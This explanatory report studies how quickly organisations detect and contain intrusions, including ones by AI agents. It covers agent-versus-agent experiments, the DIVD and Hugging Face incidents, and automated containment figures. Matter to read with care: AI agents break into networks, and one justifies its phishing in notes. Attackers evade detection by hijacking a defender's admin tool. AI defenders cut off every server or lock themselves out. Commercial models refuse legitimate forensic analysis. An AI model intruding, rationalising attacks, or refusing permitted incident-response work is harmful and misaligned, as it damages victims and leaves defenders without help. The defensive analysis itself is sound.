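In the two smaller networks, the undefended attacker needed 29 and 22 minutes to capture a first target. In the six-machine network, the defenders finished their initial work well within that time, in 3 to 15 minutes. However, they began closing off machines as soon as the session started, without waiting for an alert. In the 30-machine network, they blocked so many connections that every server became unreachable. The attacker captured nothing, but a real company's employees would presumably have been unable to work.

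Defending just one machine achieved much less. The attacker still captured four of the six targets in the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 in the larger one, because other machines had the same flaw as the defended one.

In the company network, the Opus defender blocked the attacker's address and changed the passwords of every account in the domain, but it left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker signed in there and read an administrator's new password from the defender's logged commands. The defence still tripled the time the attacker needed, which would have given a human team eight more hours to intervene.

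The smaller defender noticed the attacker in the company network after about 20 minutes instead of two hours. But it never changed the important passwords, and four hours in, it locked itself out of its own machine. Early detection didn't help because the defender never effectively contained the attacker, which took as many machines as it had with no defender.

The military network produced the clearest sequence of detection and response. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and finished containing it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours looking for a way around the blocks and never took over a machine. But strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already keeping it out, so the outcome can't be credited to the 48-minute response. The smaller defender also lost nothing, even though it put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of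 the ones under attack.

These results come from very few runs, and the conditions favoured the defenders. In the company and military networks, the defenders started 30 minutes before the attacker and had a map of the network and the administrators' passwords. Alias Robotics, the company that led the research, also developed the smaller defender.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 20 runs in the company and military networks. The attacker, again Opus 4.6, this time imitated five state-linked hacking groups, each against both defenders in both networks. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, each taking over between 2 and 12 machines. In the military network, nine attacks took over no machines, and the tenth took over two after the defender's session had ended.

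The defenders took between eight minutes and two hours to notice the attacker, with a median of 30 minutes across the 13 runs with a detection time. Balassone and colleagues write that three attackers went unnoticed, but their run-by-run results list four. Defenders usually noticed the attacker's network scans or password guessing, which supports the view that agents are noisy, at least at the start. None of the attackers used traditional methods of concealment.

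The attackers became harder to detect once they were inside. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's own tool for managing its machines and used it to send commands that looked like ordinary administration. The chance of detecting each step can therefore fall sharply halfway through an intrusion, which makes early alerts more valuable than they are in the usable-detection model.

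Detection time was a poor guide to the outcome. The fastest detection, after eight minutes, came in a run where the attacker went on to take all 12 machines. A usable detection gives the defender time to act, but it helps only if the defender takes the right action. The outcome depended more on whether the defender had changed the preset passwords on its security tools and whether the network's layout prevented the attacker from moving between its parts.

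Two other projects test different kinds of defence. *ZERO-APT* (2026) tests an AI attacker against an AI monitor at three levels of difficulty. At the weakest level, the monitor has no detection rules and has to pick the attack out of logs full of normal activity. *BlueSTAR* (2026), from Northeastern University and the company Punch Cyber, uses fixed rules for known threats and language models for ambiguous ones, because raw logs arrive faster than current models can read them. Its developers ran seven attack chains against it in two live test networks and report that it contained known threats quickly and also defended against credential theft and simultaneous attackers. Their measure of success accounts for disruption caused by the defence, so making every server unreachable wouldn't earn a perfect score.

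None of these experiments isolates the effect of speed. The fastest complete takeover in Balassone and colleagues' runs took 84 minutes, so a team that takes 60 minutes to respond could still have used a detection from the first 24 minutes. No attacker came close to finishing in five minutes, where the model predicts the largest loss. A direct test would run the same attacker at several speeds, by adding pauses between its actions, against a defender with a fixed response delay.

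## Where do defenders lose time?

Defenders often lose more time after the first alert than before it, because they wait for someone to read the alert and then for someone with the authority to act. Capita lost most of 58 hours this way in 2023. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) seems to have had the same problem in September 2026, when an AI agent broke into its network. In other recent cases, nobody noticed anything until the intruder had finished. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to classify, because monitoring software detected it, but possibly only after the intruding agents had been at work for most of a weekend.

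### A noisy intruder at DIVD

DIVD is a non-profit whose researchers, mostly volunteers, look for security flaws and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. The intruder got in through Zammad, an open-source helpdesk program, by combining two flaws that its developers didn't know about. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) explains that one flaw let an outsider run code without logging in, and the other turned limited rights into root access, meaning full control of the machine. According to DIVD, this took seconds. The intruder could reach other services from the helpdesk server but hadn't yet moved beyond it, so this isn't a breakout time.

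Sources differ on when DIVD noticed the attack. Help Net Security dates the attack to 21 September, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* reports that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September. The later date is probably the date of the announcement. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident-response team, lists the case as starting on 22 September and published its first post about it on the 24th. The team also dates a second case to the 24th, for flaws it found in Zammad while investigating the first, so the investigation was probably already under way by then.

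Press accounts also conflict on the time between the break-in and the response. In one version, an alert came within 15 minutes, nobody examined it for seven hours, and the intruder was active for almost 22 hours. Another gives 19 minutes, 19 hours and 9 hours. In both, the first alert seems to have come within about 20 minutes and the first examination at least seven hours later, so triage was slow in either version.

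If the first version is right, and its 22 hours begin at initial access, the time divides as follows.

| Interval | Length | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access to alert | 15 min | 1% |
| Alert to first examination | 7 h | 32% |
| First examination to end of activity | About 14 h 45 min | 67% |

The seven-hour wait is the most embarrassing figure, but the intruder was active for twice that long after somebody began investigating. Defenders may have spent some of that time working out what the alert meant and some finding every machine and account the intruder could use.

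DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", so stealth doesn't explain the delay. The agent had placed itself between users and a login service to intercept their sign-ins, then disrupted its own interception by trying common passwords against many accounts. This activity set off alerts, but they did little to help DIVD while nobody was reading them.

In November, DIVD named the attacker's software as ARTEX (Lahousse, 2026, *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD*). ARTEX connects language models to security testing tools and needs only an initial instruction in ordinary language (The Straits Times, *AI tool Artex hijacked for hacking globally, drawing FBI warning*). *Hacken zonder vakkennis* (Welingelichte Kringen) reports that the FBI, which warned about ARTEX on 13 November, considers ARTEX attacks conspicuous but often too fast for human defenders. Some attackers went from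 first reconnaissance to administrator rights in under three hours. If an alert about such an attack waited seven hours, the analyst who opened it would be at least four hours too late to stop the attacker from gaining those rights.

### What the network's layout saved

The intruder took data about DIVD's volunteers, including email addresses and possibly contact details, which criminals could use to impersonate the institute's staff. The theft could have been much worse, because DIVD handles reports of flaws that software makers haven't fixed yet and, by its own count, has notified people of more than 27 million leaked credentials in 2026.

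DIVD credits its staff's response after detection and the network's segmentation with limiting the damage. Segmentation divides a network into parts with restricted connections between them. Root access gives an intruder control of everything on one server, but it doesn't open connections that equipment elsewhere in the network blocks. Segmentation was also in place during the hours before anyone looked at the alert, when staff couldn't yet respond. The intruder could still reach the services that the helpdesk server could contact, and DIVD said that some damage was already done when its staff stepped in.

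### How sure is DIVD that an agent did it?

The attacker's scripts contained notes in which the agent justified its actions, including why they weren't really phishing. DIVD thinks a human attacker wouldn't bother to write these. The notes are good evidence that a language model wrote the scripts but, as in Sysdig's November 2025 case, not that it decided when to run them. The intruder also repeatedly chose a new step immediately after seeing the result of the last one, which is better evidence of an agent.

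DIVD said the notes support its assessment that the attack was agentic. The summary on DIVD CSIRT's site describes an attack "involving AI agents", which doesn't rule out that a person also took part. Clubic's *Une IA autonome s'introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité* reports that the attacker exploited a flaw to get in and only then handed over to the agent. DIVD later attributed the speed of the whole sequence, from hijacked session to root access, to the agent. Both accounts can be true if the attacker handed over between exploiting the first flaw and the second. Nobody has established whether the attacker wanted DIVD's data or was trying out a tool.

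The doubt about who was choosing the steps matters less for the response than for the historical record, because DIVD's staff had to isolate the same machines and change the same passwords either way.

### Hugging Face, from the inside

The Hugging Face intrusion was far larger. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates it to 11–13 July. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Hugging Face knew none of this at the time. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

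Softprom's *AI-Agent Cyberattacks*, a summary by a software distributor, says that Hugging Face detected the activity itself. A language model was triaging its security telemetry, the records that monitoring software collects from servers and accounts. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, but hadn't altered the public models and software packages that other organisations download.

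It isn't clear how long the agents had been active when the triage system picked them out. OpenAI gives a starting date of Saturday 11 July, while Cyber Management Alliance's *When AI Attacks and Defends* places the attack in the week beginning Monday 13 July. The earlier date may be when the agents first acted, and the later one when Hugging Face recognised them. If so, the delay before recognition was up to two days and fell on a weekend.

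This intrusion was slow enough for people to stop. If the agents had needed the full two and a half days (60 hours) to reach their goal, even a team that took 12 hours to respond could have stopped them by detecting them within the first 48 hours. The agents presumably reached some of the data well before the end, so defenders had less time than that, but probably still much more than the 29 minutes of an average breakout. Recognising the intrusion early would have helped Hugging Face more than containing it a few minutes faster.

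There may have been warnings even earlier. SANS advertised a livestream with figures from an unnamed affected company, where an intruding agent issued about 20,000 commands and took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full parallel attack. SANS also mentions AI tools that got in the investigators' way, which fits Hugging Face. If this is the same intrusion, the defenders had several days to notice the reconnaissance. That is hard, because strangers constantly scan any large website and very few of them get in.

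### Models that refused to help

Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, its staff had to work out what the agents had done, from a record of about 17,600 actions. Zentera, a company that sells network security, says some of these were decoys. Suppose an analyst needs 30 seconds to judge each action. One person would need

17,600 × 30 s ≈ 147 hours,

or more than three and a half working weeks. Six analysts working without a break would need about a day. Softprom reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline within hours.

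Hugging Face's first attempt to use AI for the forensic work failed because the providers of leading commercial models had safeguards that blocked its requests, according to LaPorte in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved*. Forensic questions tend to include the intruder's own commands and code, which an automatic filter can easily misclassify as a request to carry out an attack. Hugging Face must have found another way, because it had the timeline soon afterwards.

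LaPorte says the refusals came during the investigation, whereas Cyber Management Alliance describes them as an obstacle to fighting back. If LaPorte is right, the refusals probably did little to delay the first containment steps. They could still have delayed the rest of the containment, because a team that doesn't know which credentials an intruder has taken can't be sure it has shut the intruder out. A company that plans to use a commercial model in an emergency could give it the logs of an old incident beforehand to see whether it refuses to analyse them.

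Defenders can also assume the worst and contain an intruder without completely reconstructing what happened. Zentera describes Hugging Face's cleanup as following this approach, in which defenders rebuild any machine they can't prove is clean and replace credentials broadly if they can't prove which ones the intruder took. This saves time on analysis but creates more work for everyone who depends on those machines and credentials.

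### Nights and weekends

An alert can be correct, urgent and prompt, and still wait until Monday. Take an organisation whose security staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday. They are on duty for 40 of the week's 168 hours. The rest consists of four nights of 16 hours and a weekend of 64. If alerts are equally likely at any hour, the average wait before anyone is there to read one is

(4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 ≈ 15 hours.

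The median wait for an alert to be read is almost nine hours, and only about 27% are read within an hour. DIVD's reported seven hours would be better than average for such a team. Real intruders can do more damage than the calculation suggests, because they can choose to attack on a Friday evening.

Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week divided by 40), not counting cover for holidays and illness. A large company can afford that, but an institute that depends on volunteers usually can't. Even Capita reportedly had only one analyst on each shift.

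The security company Barracuda gave an AI supplier an access key to its cloud systems for a project and never revoked the key. Someone hacked the supplier in October 2026. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the attacker first used the key at 5.33 a.m. Dutch time on Sunday 1 November, and within a day had moved from cloud accounts to a data-analysis system, Barracuda's source code and the servers that run its products. An employee noticed something odd on 4 November, after the attack had ended.

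Weekend staffing explains only part of the delay. The attacker did most of the spreading on Sunday, but nobody noticed on Monday or Tuesday either. More weekend staff would have helped only if something had alerted them. Barracuda's logs also recorded too little to show what the attacker had viewed, so the company replaced every key the attacker could have accessed.

Darktrace, a British security company, describes a customer whose device was infected with malware that uses machines to flood websites with traffic. Darktrace's SOC sent several alerts, but the customer had to quarantine the device by hand and didn't do so until a few hours after the initial breach, probably because it was early morning and its employees weren't online yet. The SOC had already done the triage, so most of the remaining delay was spent waiting for the customer's decision. Darktrace uses the case to promote its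 software, which would have acted without waiting, but its explanation of the delay is plausible.

### How a queue turns minutes into hours

Staff who are on duty may still be busy with other alerts. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of how long an alert then waits. Suppose one analyst takes ten minutes on average to triage an alert, and so can handle six an hour. If alerts arrive at random at a rate of *a* an hour, and the time each one takes varies at random around the average, the average time from alert to judgement in hours is

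1 / (6 − *a*).

| Alerts per hour | Average time to judgement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 min |
| 4 | 30 min |
| 5 | 1 h |
| 5.5 | 2 h |
| 5.9 | 10 h |

At three alerts an hour, the analyst takes 20 minutes on average to reach a judgement, which leaves nine minutes before an average breakout. At five and a half, the average rises to two hours, even though the analyst works just as fast. Idle time keeps the queue short, so a manager who fills an analyst's occasional idle half-hour with more work will make alerts wait longer.

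Staff can put urgent alerts first, which protects the important ones as long as the software ranks them correctly. At Capita, the software didn't give the decisive alert top priority. The other remedy is to make triage quicker. If a language model takes one minute for each alert instead of ten, it can handle 60 an hour, and at 5.9 alerts an hour the average time to judgement falls from ten hours to just over a minute. A system like Hugging Face's is attractive for this speed, and it also works at weekends. But the calculation doesn't measure the model's accuracy, and quickly dismissing a real alert saves no time.

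Agents also add to the queue because they take many actions that can raise alerts. If 1% of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face had raised an alert, there would have been 176 alerts in 60 hours, or about three an hour. An analyst who already gets three routine alerts an hour would then be almost exactly at full capacity. However, about half of the alerts would be real, so the analyst would probably open a real one early. The bigger danger is that many alerts about one machine delay the only alert about another.

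### Who is allowed to pull the plug?

Tim Burke, who runs the managed-IT company Quest Technology Management, told Infosecurity Magazine after the DIVD attack that organisations should know in advance who has the authority to order containment. He would spend the first hour isolating machines, restricting accounts and blocking suspicious connections while the team works out what happened. Schwartau gave much the same advice in the 1990s.

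Defenders may also lose time when the person with authority to take a system offline works for another company. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* carries Reuters' account of the largest Cairn campaign that NorForge observed. One victim, the engine manufacturer Cummins, said it was investigating a report of an attack on a website run by an outside supplier. A company in that position may not be able to take its own site offline without calling the supplier first. Another victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the affected site was standalone and held only product support information. A team could shut down a site like that on much weaker evidence than it would need for a payroll server.

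Calling in help also takes time. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026), a note for company lawyers on the ARTEX warning, advises companies to bring in incident responders, forensic investigators, insurers and legal counsel without delay. It adds that responders may be short of staff during a surge of attacks. Signing a retainer beforehand helps, but if agents let one criminal attack hundreds of organisations at once, many of the victims will be calling the same few firms in the same week, and those firms will have a limited number of investigators.

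### Would faster detection have been enough?

An instant alert would have changed little at DIVD. If the first press version is right, it would have saved 15 minutes out of almost 22 hours, and nobody would have read it for seven hours. Reading the alert immediately would have helped far more, but it might still not have protected the volunteers' data, because that depends on when the intruder copied it. An intruder who gets root access in seconds may take whatever they can reach before any person can respond.

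The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for two and a half days, so an earlier alert, on the Saturday, might have shortened the intrusion by a day or more. But a person or software would have had to act on it that same day.

The other cases differ in the same way.

| Case | When anyone or anything noticed | Slowest stage | Would an instant alert have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capita, 2023 | Alert within 10 min | Triage | No |
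| DIVD, September 2026 | Alert within about 20 min, by press accounts | Triage and containment | No |
| Darktrace's customer | Alerts before the working day | Decision | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Possibly after up to two days | Probably detection | Only with a response over the weekend |
| Barracuda, November 2026 | After three days | Detection | Only with a response on the Sunday |
| Kennedy's customer, 2026 | After about 4.5 h | Detection | Only with containment within 14 min |

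The last row comes from David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who described a customer's emergency on CNN. IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* reports his account, which nobody has independently verified. He said more than 30 types of AI agents probed the company at once, signed in with valid passwords, bypassed two-factor authentication, stole a large amount of data and encrypted the company's files, all in 14 minutes. Staff noticed only when an outage began about four and a half hours later.

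If Kennedy's timings are right, that company lost its time in detection, but faster detection wouldn't have been enough. A SOC that met the 1-10-60 targets would have finished investigating with three or four minutes left to choose and carry out a response before the encryption was complete, and the data might already have been stolen. Very few organisations can get a person to approve shutting down a file server in that time, especially at night.

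## What does automated containment do, and how quickly?

Automated containment can cut off a machine, an account or a connection within minutes. In one case that Microsoft documented second by second, its software isolated an employee's computer 128 seconds after the first alert. That is well under the average breakout time of 29 minutes, but longer than the record of 27 seconds. Even fast containment may not stop an attack, since some intruders have carried on after software blocked them by using other accounts or working from machines the software didn't cover.

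### From signal to action

Microsoft's system is called automatic attack disruption. It belongs to Microsoft Defender, a group of products that monitor computers, accounts, email and cloud services.

The products first collect events, such as a program starting or one machine connecting to another, and then link related events into a single incident. Suppose a clerk's account signs in from a new country, a password-stealing program runs on her laptop ten minutes later, and the laptop then contacts 40 file servers. An analyst might explain away any one of these events, but together they look like an attack.

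Next, the system scores the incident and works out which machines and accounts the intruder controls. Microsoft uses several kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. It requires at least 99% "confidence" before the software acts, by which it means precision, so at least 99 of every 100 containment actions should hit a real intrusion. New detectors run in an audit mode before Microsoft releases them widely.

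The same evidence can count for more on some machines than on others. Dor Fenigshtein (2025), in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, explains that a weak signal deserves more attention on a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords, because little routine activity happens there. When an alert doesn't name a user, the system looks for one, for example by tracing who set up the service that ran the malicious program. Fenigshtein claims that this approach stopped attacks several days earlier in 40% of incidents, and in another 40% caught attacks that Defender would previously have missed, but doesn't state the number of incidents.

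The system checks the customer's settings before it acts. An administrator can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices or network addresses, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. Customers who want to opt out entirely must file a support request, and they still receive the alerts. Exemptions keep important services running, but an intruder who takes over an exempt administrator's account can continue using it.

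Microsoft's attack disruption acts without manual approval even at the "semi" level of automation, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. The setting is easy to misread because Microsoft's page on exemptions describes a "semi" level at which all remediation requires approval. A company that chose this level so that a person would confirm every isolation would get automatic isolation anyway. To prevent it, the company would have to choose "no automated response", which also turns off automated investigation for the devices covered by that setting.

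The last step is to reverse the containment. Isolation expires after a set time, and staff can release a machine or re-enable an account sooner. Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, because an early release may let the attacker resume. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support article from the security-monitoring company Red Canary, describes machines that stay isolated because they have lost contact with the console that has to release them. Other software may also reverse containment by accident. For example, a script may re-enable any current employee's account it finds disabled.

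### When the clock starts

The 128-second case comes from QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the internet. Microsoft gives these times.

| Time | Event | Since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | Employee opens the file | Up to 53 min before |
| 09:23:20 | Two detectors raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | System chooses isolation | 102 s |
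| 09:25:16 | Isolation begins | 116 s |
| 09:25:28 | Machine is isolated | 128 s |

Linking the alerts and choosing an action took 102 seconds, or 80% of the total, while the isolation took 12 seconds. Faster isolation would therefore save very little time. Requiring less evidence before acting might save more, but it would lead to more mistakes.

The response time is measured from the alert, and it isn't clear how much earlier the intrusion began. The timeline places the opening of the file somewhere in a 52-minute window, but a list of techniques on the same page dates it to about 09:23:20. So isolation came anywhere from 2 to 55 minutes after the file was opened. If it took 55 minutes, an average criminal would have broken out long before the first alert. This intruder hadn't tried to reach another machine, so the response was early enough either way.

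Microsoft (2025) reports another success whose speed can be measured from two starting points. A global shipping company suffered a ransomware attack in February 2025 that was stopped "in under two minutes", according to the headline. Encryption stopped 68 seconds after it began, but the disruption came 14 minutes after Microsoft first observed the attack. If the disruption ended the encryption, the defenders had nearly 13 minutes of warning before the first file was lost. At 14 minutes, this response took more than six times as long as the one at QNET.

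Microsoft's usual claim, that it disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average, depends just as much on when timing starts. Microsoft (2024) published this figure in September 2024 and repeated it at its Ignite conference in November 2025. The average may have stayed the same for 14 months, or the company may have reused an old number. Neither announcement defines the starting point. Three minutes would be excellent if measured from an intruder's first suspicious sign-in, but could allow serious damage if measured from the start of encryption, since Microsoft warns that attackers can now encrypt thousands of devices in less than five minutes. The page with that warning also reports that a customer's likelihood of suffering encryption fell by 300%, which is impossible because a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

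### What each action stops

Each containment action closes some of an intruder's routes and leaves others open.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating a machine | Nearly all its network traffic, including the intruder's remote control | Programs already running on it; stolen passwords used elsewhere |
| Making other machines refuse it | Its connections to protected machines | Its connections to unprotected machines |
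| Disabling an account | New sign-ins with that account | The intruder's other accounts; malware already installed |
| Revoking sessions | Sign-ins that are already active | A new sign-in, if the password still works |
| Revoking a key | A program's or intruder's use of that key | Other keys; accounts the intruder created with it |
| Blocking an address | Traffic from that address | The same intruder at another address |

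Microsoft offers two ways to cut off a compromised machine, isolation and containment. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, in isolation, software on the machine cuts its own connections, while in containment, the other protected machines block communication with it. Containment can therefore work against a visitor's laptop or a forgotten server with no security software. Isolation also cuts the intruder's link from outside, which containment does not.

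Disabling an account on the company's account server blocks new sign-ins to every system that relies on that server. Microsoft can also "contain" a user, so that protected machines reject the account while it remains active. This disrupts less of the person's work, but an intruder may still be able to use the account to open a cloud service.

After a successful sign-in, a browser or program holds a token, a piece of data that proves who the user is, so it doesn't have to ask for the password every time. An intruder who copies the token can continue without the password, and the token may still work after defenders change the password. Defenders therefore need to revoke sessions too, but if they do only that, the intruder may sign in again. Keys for cloud services work much like passwords for programs, so revoking one can also stop a legitimate program that relies on it.

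Blocking an address is fast and easily reversed, but the intruder in Sysdig's May 2026 case sent commands from six addresses in quick succession.

Some machines, such as domain controllers, are too important to isolate, because cutting them off would stop legitimate users from signing in as well as stopping the intruder. Aviv Sharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, describes a partial form of containment for such servers, which blocks the functions the attacker is using and keeps the essential ones running. But the intruder may find another use for a function that remains open.

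### Playbooks and agents

The simplest automation is a playbook, a fixed rule that ties a type of alert to an action. *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, from the Israeli security company Check Point, describes one. When Defender detects a high-severity infection, the playbook isolates the machine immediately or after an administrator approves. A playbook is quick and predictable, but it treats a receptionist's laptop and a hospital's booking server alike unless somebody has written an exception. It also can't reach a machine that is switched off. According to Red Canary's *Contain Threats with Network Isolation*, the request waits in a queue until the machine reconnects.

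Microsoft's system does more than a playbook, because its models analyse the whole incident before selecting from a fixed set of actions. At QNET, the models found malicious code on one machine and no sign of lateral movement, so isolating that machine was sensible. A standard playbook then isolated it.

An AI agent could investigate further before acting. It might read the clerk's travel bookings to explain a foreign sign-in, or search other laptops for the same malicious file. If it makes 12 queries at ten seconds each, it adds two minutes to the response, which would roughly double the delay at QNET. That is acceptable when breakout takes 29 minutes, and worthwhile if it prevents a mistaken shutdown. When breakout takes four minutes, the extra delay could let the intruder spread before the agent acts.

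Experiments suggest that defending agents are slower. In one by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the Opus defender needed 16 minutes, although it was protecting a whole military network rather than one computer. Agents can also make mistakes that nobody would write into a playbook, such as putting firewall rules on the wrong machine.

### Who has to say yes?

People can control automated containment in three ways. They can approve each step the software proposes before it acts. They can have a right to veto, where the software announces a step and goes ahead unless someone objects within a set time. Or they can let the software act immediately, then review the result and reverse any mistakes.

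These arrangements differ most when nobody is watching. DIVD's first alert reportedly went unread for seven hours. Requiring approval would have delayed containment by at least that long. A one-minute veto window would have delayed it by one minute, and review afterwards wouldn't have delayed it at all. A veto is of little use at night, however, because the software will nearly always go ahead before anyone sees the alert.

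A company can use different arrangements for different systems. It could let software isolate laptops at any hour, allow a one-minute veto before disabling a manager's account, and require approval before cutting off the payroll server. The sensible choice depends on how much damage the action would do if the alert were false, and how much damage an intruder could do during the delay.

The American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton argues that organisations should approve many actions in advance. According to ExecutiveBiz, it recommends that software automatically isolate compromised systems, block malicious traffic and revoke suspicious access, within thresholds the organisation sets. Leaders would have to decide who has authority over these actions and how much disruption to accept, which they can do more calmly before an attack than during one. Booz Allen sells cyber-defence services, but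 its argument doesn't depend on any particular product.

AWS's *Agentic security* also advises companies to contain some behaviour immediately and leave other cases to human judgement. The advice concerns AI agents that companies run themselves, whose harmful actions may be accidents rather than attacks. The same approach makes sense for intruders, because mistaken containment can stop legitimate work in both cases.

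By default, Microsoft's software acts first and people review its actions afterwards, though customers can set exemptions beforehand. A spokesperson quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recommended exempting particular users, devices or addresses rather than opting out. But someone must still be able to sign in to do the review, and in a student's test that the article describes, the software disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's.

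### Four minutes against sixteen hours

ReliaQuest makes the largest claims for automation.

| Year of data | With automation | By hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "As little as" 3 min | 6.3 h | 126 to 1 |
| 2025 | 4 min | 16 h | 240 to 1 |

Even within its February 2026 release, ReliaQuest gives the manual time first as a maximum ("up to 16 hours") and later as an average ("16 hours on average"). Its version on a press-release service combines them as "up to 16 hours on average", which could mean the average for the slowest customer or group.

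The 3-minute figure for 2024 has a similar problem. ReliaQuest describes customers who cut their mean time to contain to "as little as" 3 minutes, so the figure is probably the best customer's average. The 4-minute figure for 2025 is an average for automated containment generally, so the difference doesn't show that automation became a third slower.

The manual figures are harder to explain. They rose from 6.3 hours to 16, with Dilgen's eight hours in between. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year. Software may have taken over the easy incidents and left people with the hard ones.

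An invented company shows how this would work. It has 100 incidents a year, and analysts contain 90 simple ones in 30 minutes each and 10 difficult ones in 16 hours each. The average is

(90 × 0.5 + 10 × 16) / 100 = 2.05 hours.

The company then lets software handle the simple incidents, which takes 4 minutes each, while its analysts handle the other ten as before. The manual average rises from about 2 hours to 16 because only the slower incidents are left for analysts. The company can now report 4 minutes with automation against 16 hours without, but the average over all 100 incidents has fallen by only 19%, to 1.66 hours.

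That small reduction in the average understates the benefit of automation, which depends on how many responses come before breakout. If breakout times follow the exponential pattern with a mean of 29 minutes, and the first sign appears at once, the company would have contained about 32 of the 100 intruders before breakout by hand. With software handling the simple cases, it would contain about 78. Nearly all of the ten difficult cases would end in breakout in both years. The nominal 240-fold speedup therefore improves the average by 19% but more than doubles the number of intruders contained in time.

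ReliaQuest doesn't say whether its incidents divide up like this, or when it starts timing automated and manual responses. If it times automated responses from when the software confirms a threat and manual ones from the first alert, only the manual figure includes triage. Customers who choose automation may also differ from those who don't. For example, they may have better records of their machines, which would help them respond faster by hand too.

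It is just as uncertain how much AI agents contribute to the speed. The 3-minute figure for 2024 is for customers using "automated workflows", and Bromley and colleagues attribute it to the automated response features of ReliaQuest's platform. The 2026 announcement attributes the 4-minute figure to "Agentic AI". If the older workflows already contained incidents in three minutes at the best customers, the newer figure is not evidence that agents made containment faster.

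A better comparison would time the software and the analysts on the same incidents. A company could run the software for three months without letting it act, record when it would have isolated each machine, and compare those times with when its analysts did so. Both times would be measured from the first alert, and every incident would be included, even those in which the software would have done nothing.

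### Why instant action can fail

Security software can only contain an attack on machines its sensors cover. Microsoft describes an attack in early 2024 on a multinational that had Defender on about 2,100 user devices and another company's product on about 1,000 servers. In the second wave, Defender protected more than 99% of the user devices, but the attacker encrypted every server that used the other product. Microsoft uses this account to sell Defender and doesn't say how the other product was configured.

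Intruders with valid passwords pose a different problem, because their first suspicious step may also be the decisive one. Microsoft describes a June 2025 attack on a public-sector organisation in which the intruder took over privileged accounts within a day of breaking in. The intruder's first malicious act with one of these accounts was to copy the data that protects every account in the organisation. The intruder would still have had the copy even if software had disabled the account a second later.

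Defender later blocked an administrator's account that the intruder was using. The intruder tried to reset the passwords of that account and others, then came back weeks later and switched to a new account each time Defender blocked one. The intruder got into at least 14 more servers by guessing passwords from the first compromised server. The attack ended on 28 July 2025, by which time Microsoft had turned on a new feature, described below.

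The number of accounts an intruder holds can matter more than how quickly software blocks each one. Suppose software blocks each account three minutes after the intruder first misuses it, and the intruder uses ten accounts one after another. The intruder then has 10 × 3 = 30 minutes of access, slightly longer than an average breakout. Cutting the delay to one minute would reduce this to ten minutes, while blocking all ten accounts three minutes after the first misuse would reduce it to three.

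Microsoft's predictive shielding restricts accounts and settings that the intruder is likely to use next. If someone steals passwords from a server, the software can restrict other accounts at risk before the thief tries them. In the public-sector attack, it blocked an administrator account with very broad privileges before the intruder had used it. This approach also restricts people whose accounts have not been misused.

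Microsoft (2026) gives a fuller account of an attack on a large educational institution. The intruder worked from a device that Defender didn't manage, and already controlled an administrator's account when the first alerts came on day 1. On day 2, Defender blocked five accounts and thousands of attempts to sign in or reach other systems. On day 5, the intruder returned with other privileged accounts and created a network-wide policy to turn off Defender's protections.

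That policy raised another alert, and predictive shielding paused the spread of new policies across the network. This kept the harmful policy away from about 85% of devices. Ten minutes later, the intruder tried to distribute ransomware by the same route, but the pause was in force and no machine was encrypted that way. The intruder also sent ransomware directly from machine to machine, and some devices were encrypted. Microsoft says it protected 97% of the devices the intruder tried to encrypt. If that 97% is the 700 devices Microsoft counts as saved, about 20 were encrypted.

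Microsoft's argument that people can't keep pace with an attacker who works in minutes is fair for the last ten minutes of this attack, but the institution had alerts on day 1. Blocking five accounts on day 2 then gave its staff about three days to find the unmanaged device and change the remaining administrators' passwords. The intruder still had working accounts on day 5, so whatever the staff did in that time wasn't enough.

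## How often would automated containment hit the wrong target?

If software isolated a machine after every alert, nearly all the machines it cut off would be uncompromised, because intrusions are so rare compared with ordinary activity that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Some mistakes are still worth accepting, because a fast intruder can do great damage while a person checks an alert. How many are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does, and isolating a clerk's laptop by mistake does far less harm than isolating a hospital server.

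### One intrusion in 300,000 machine-days

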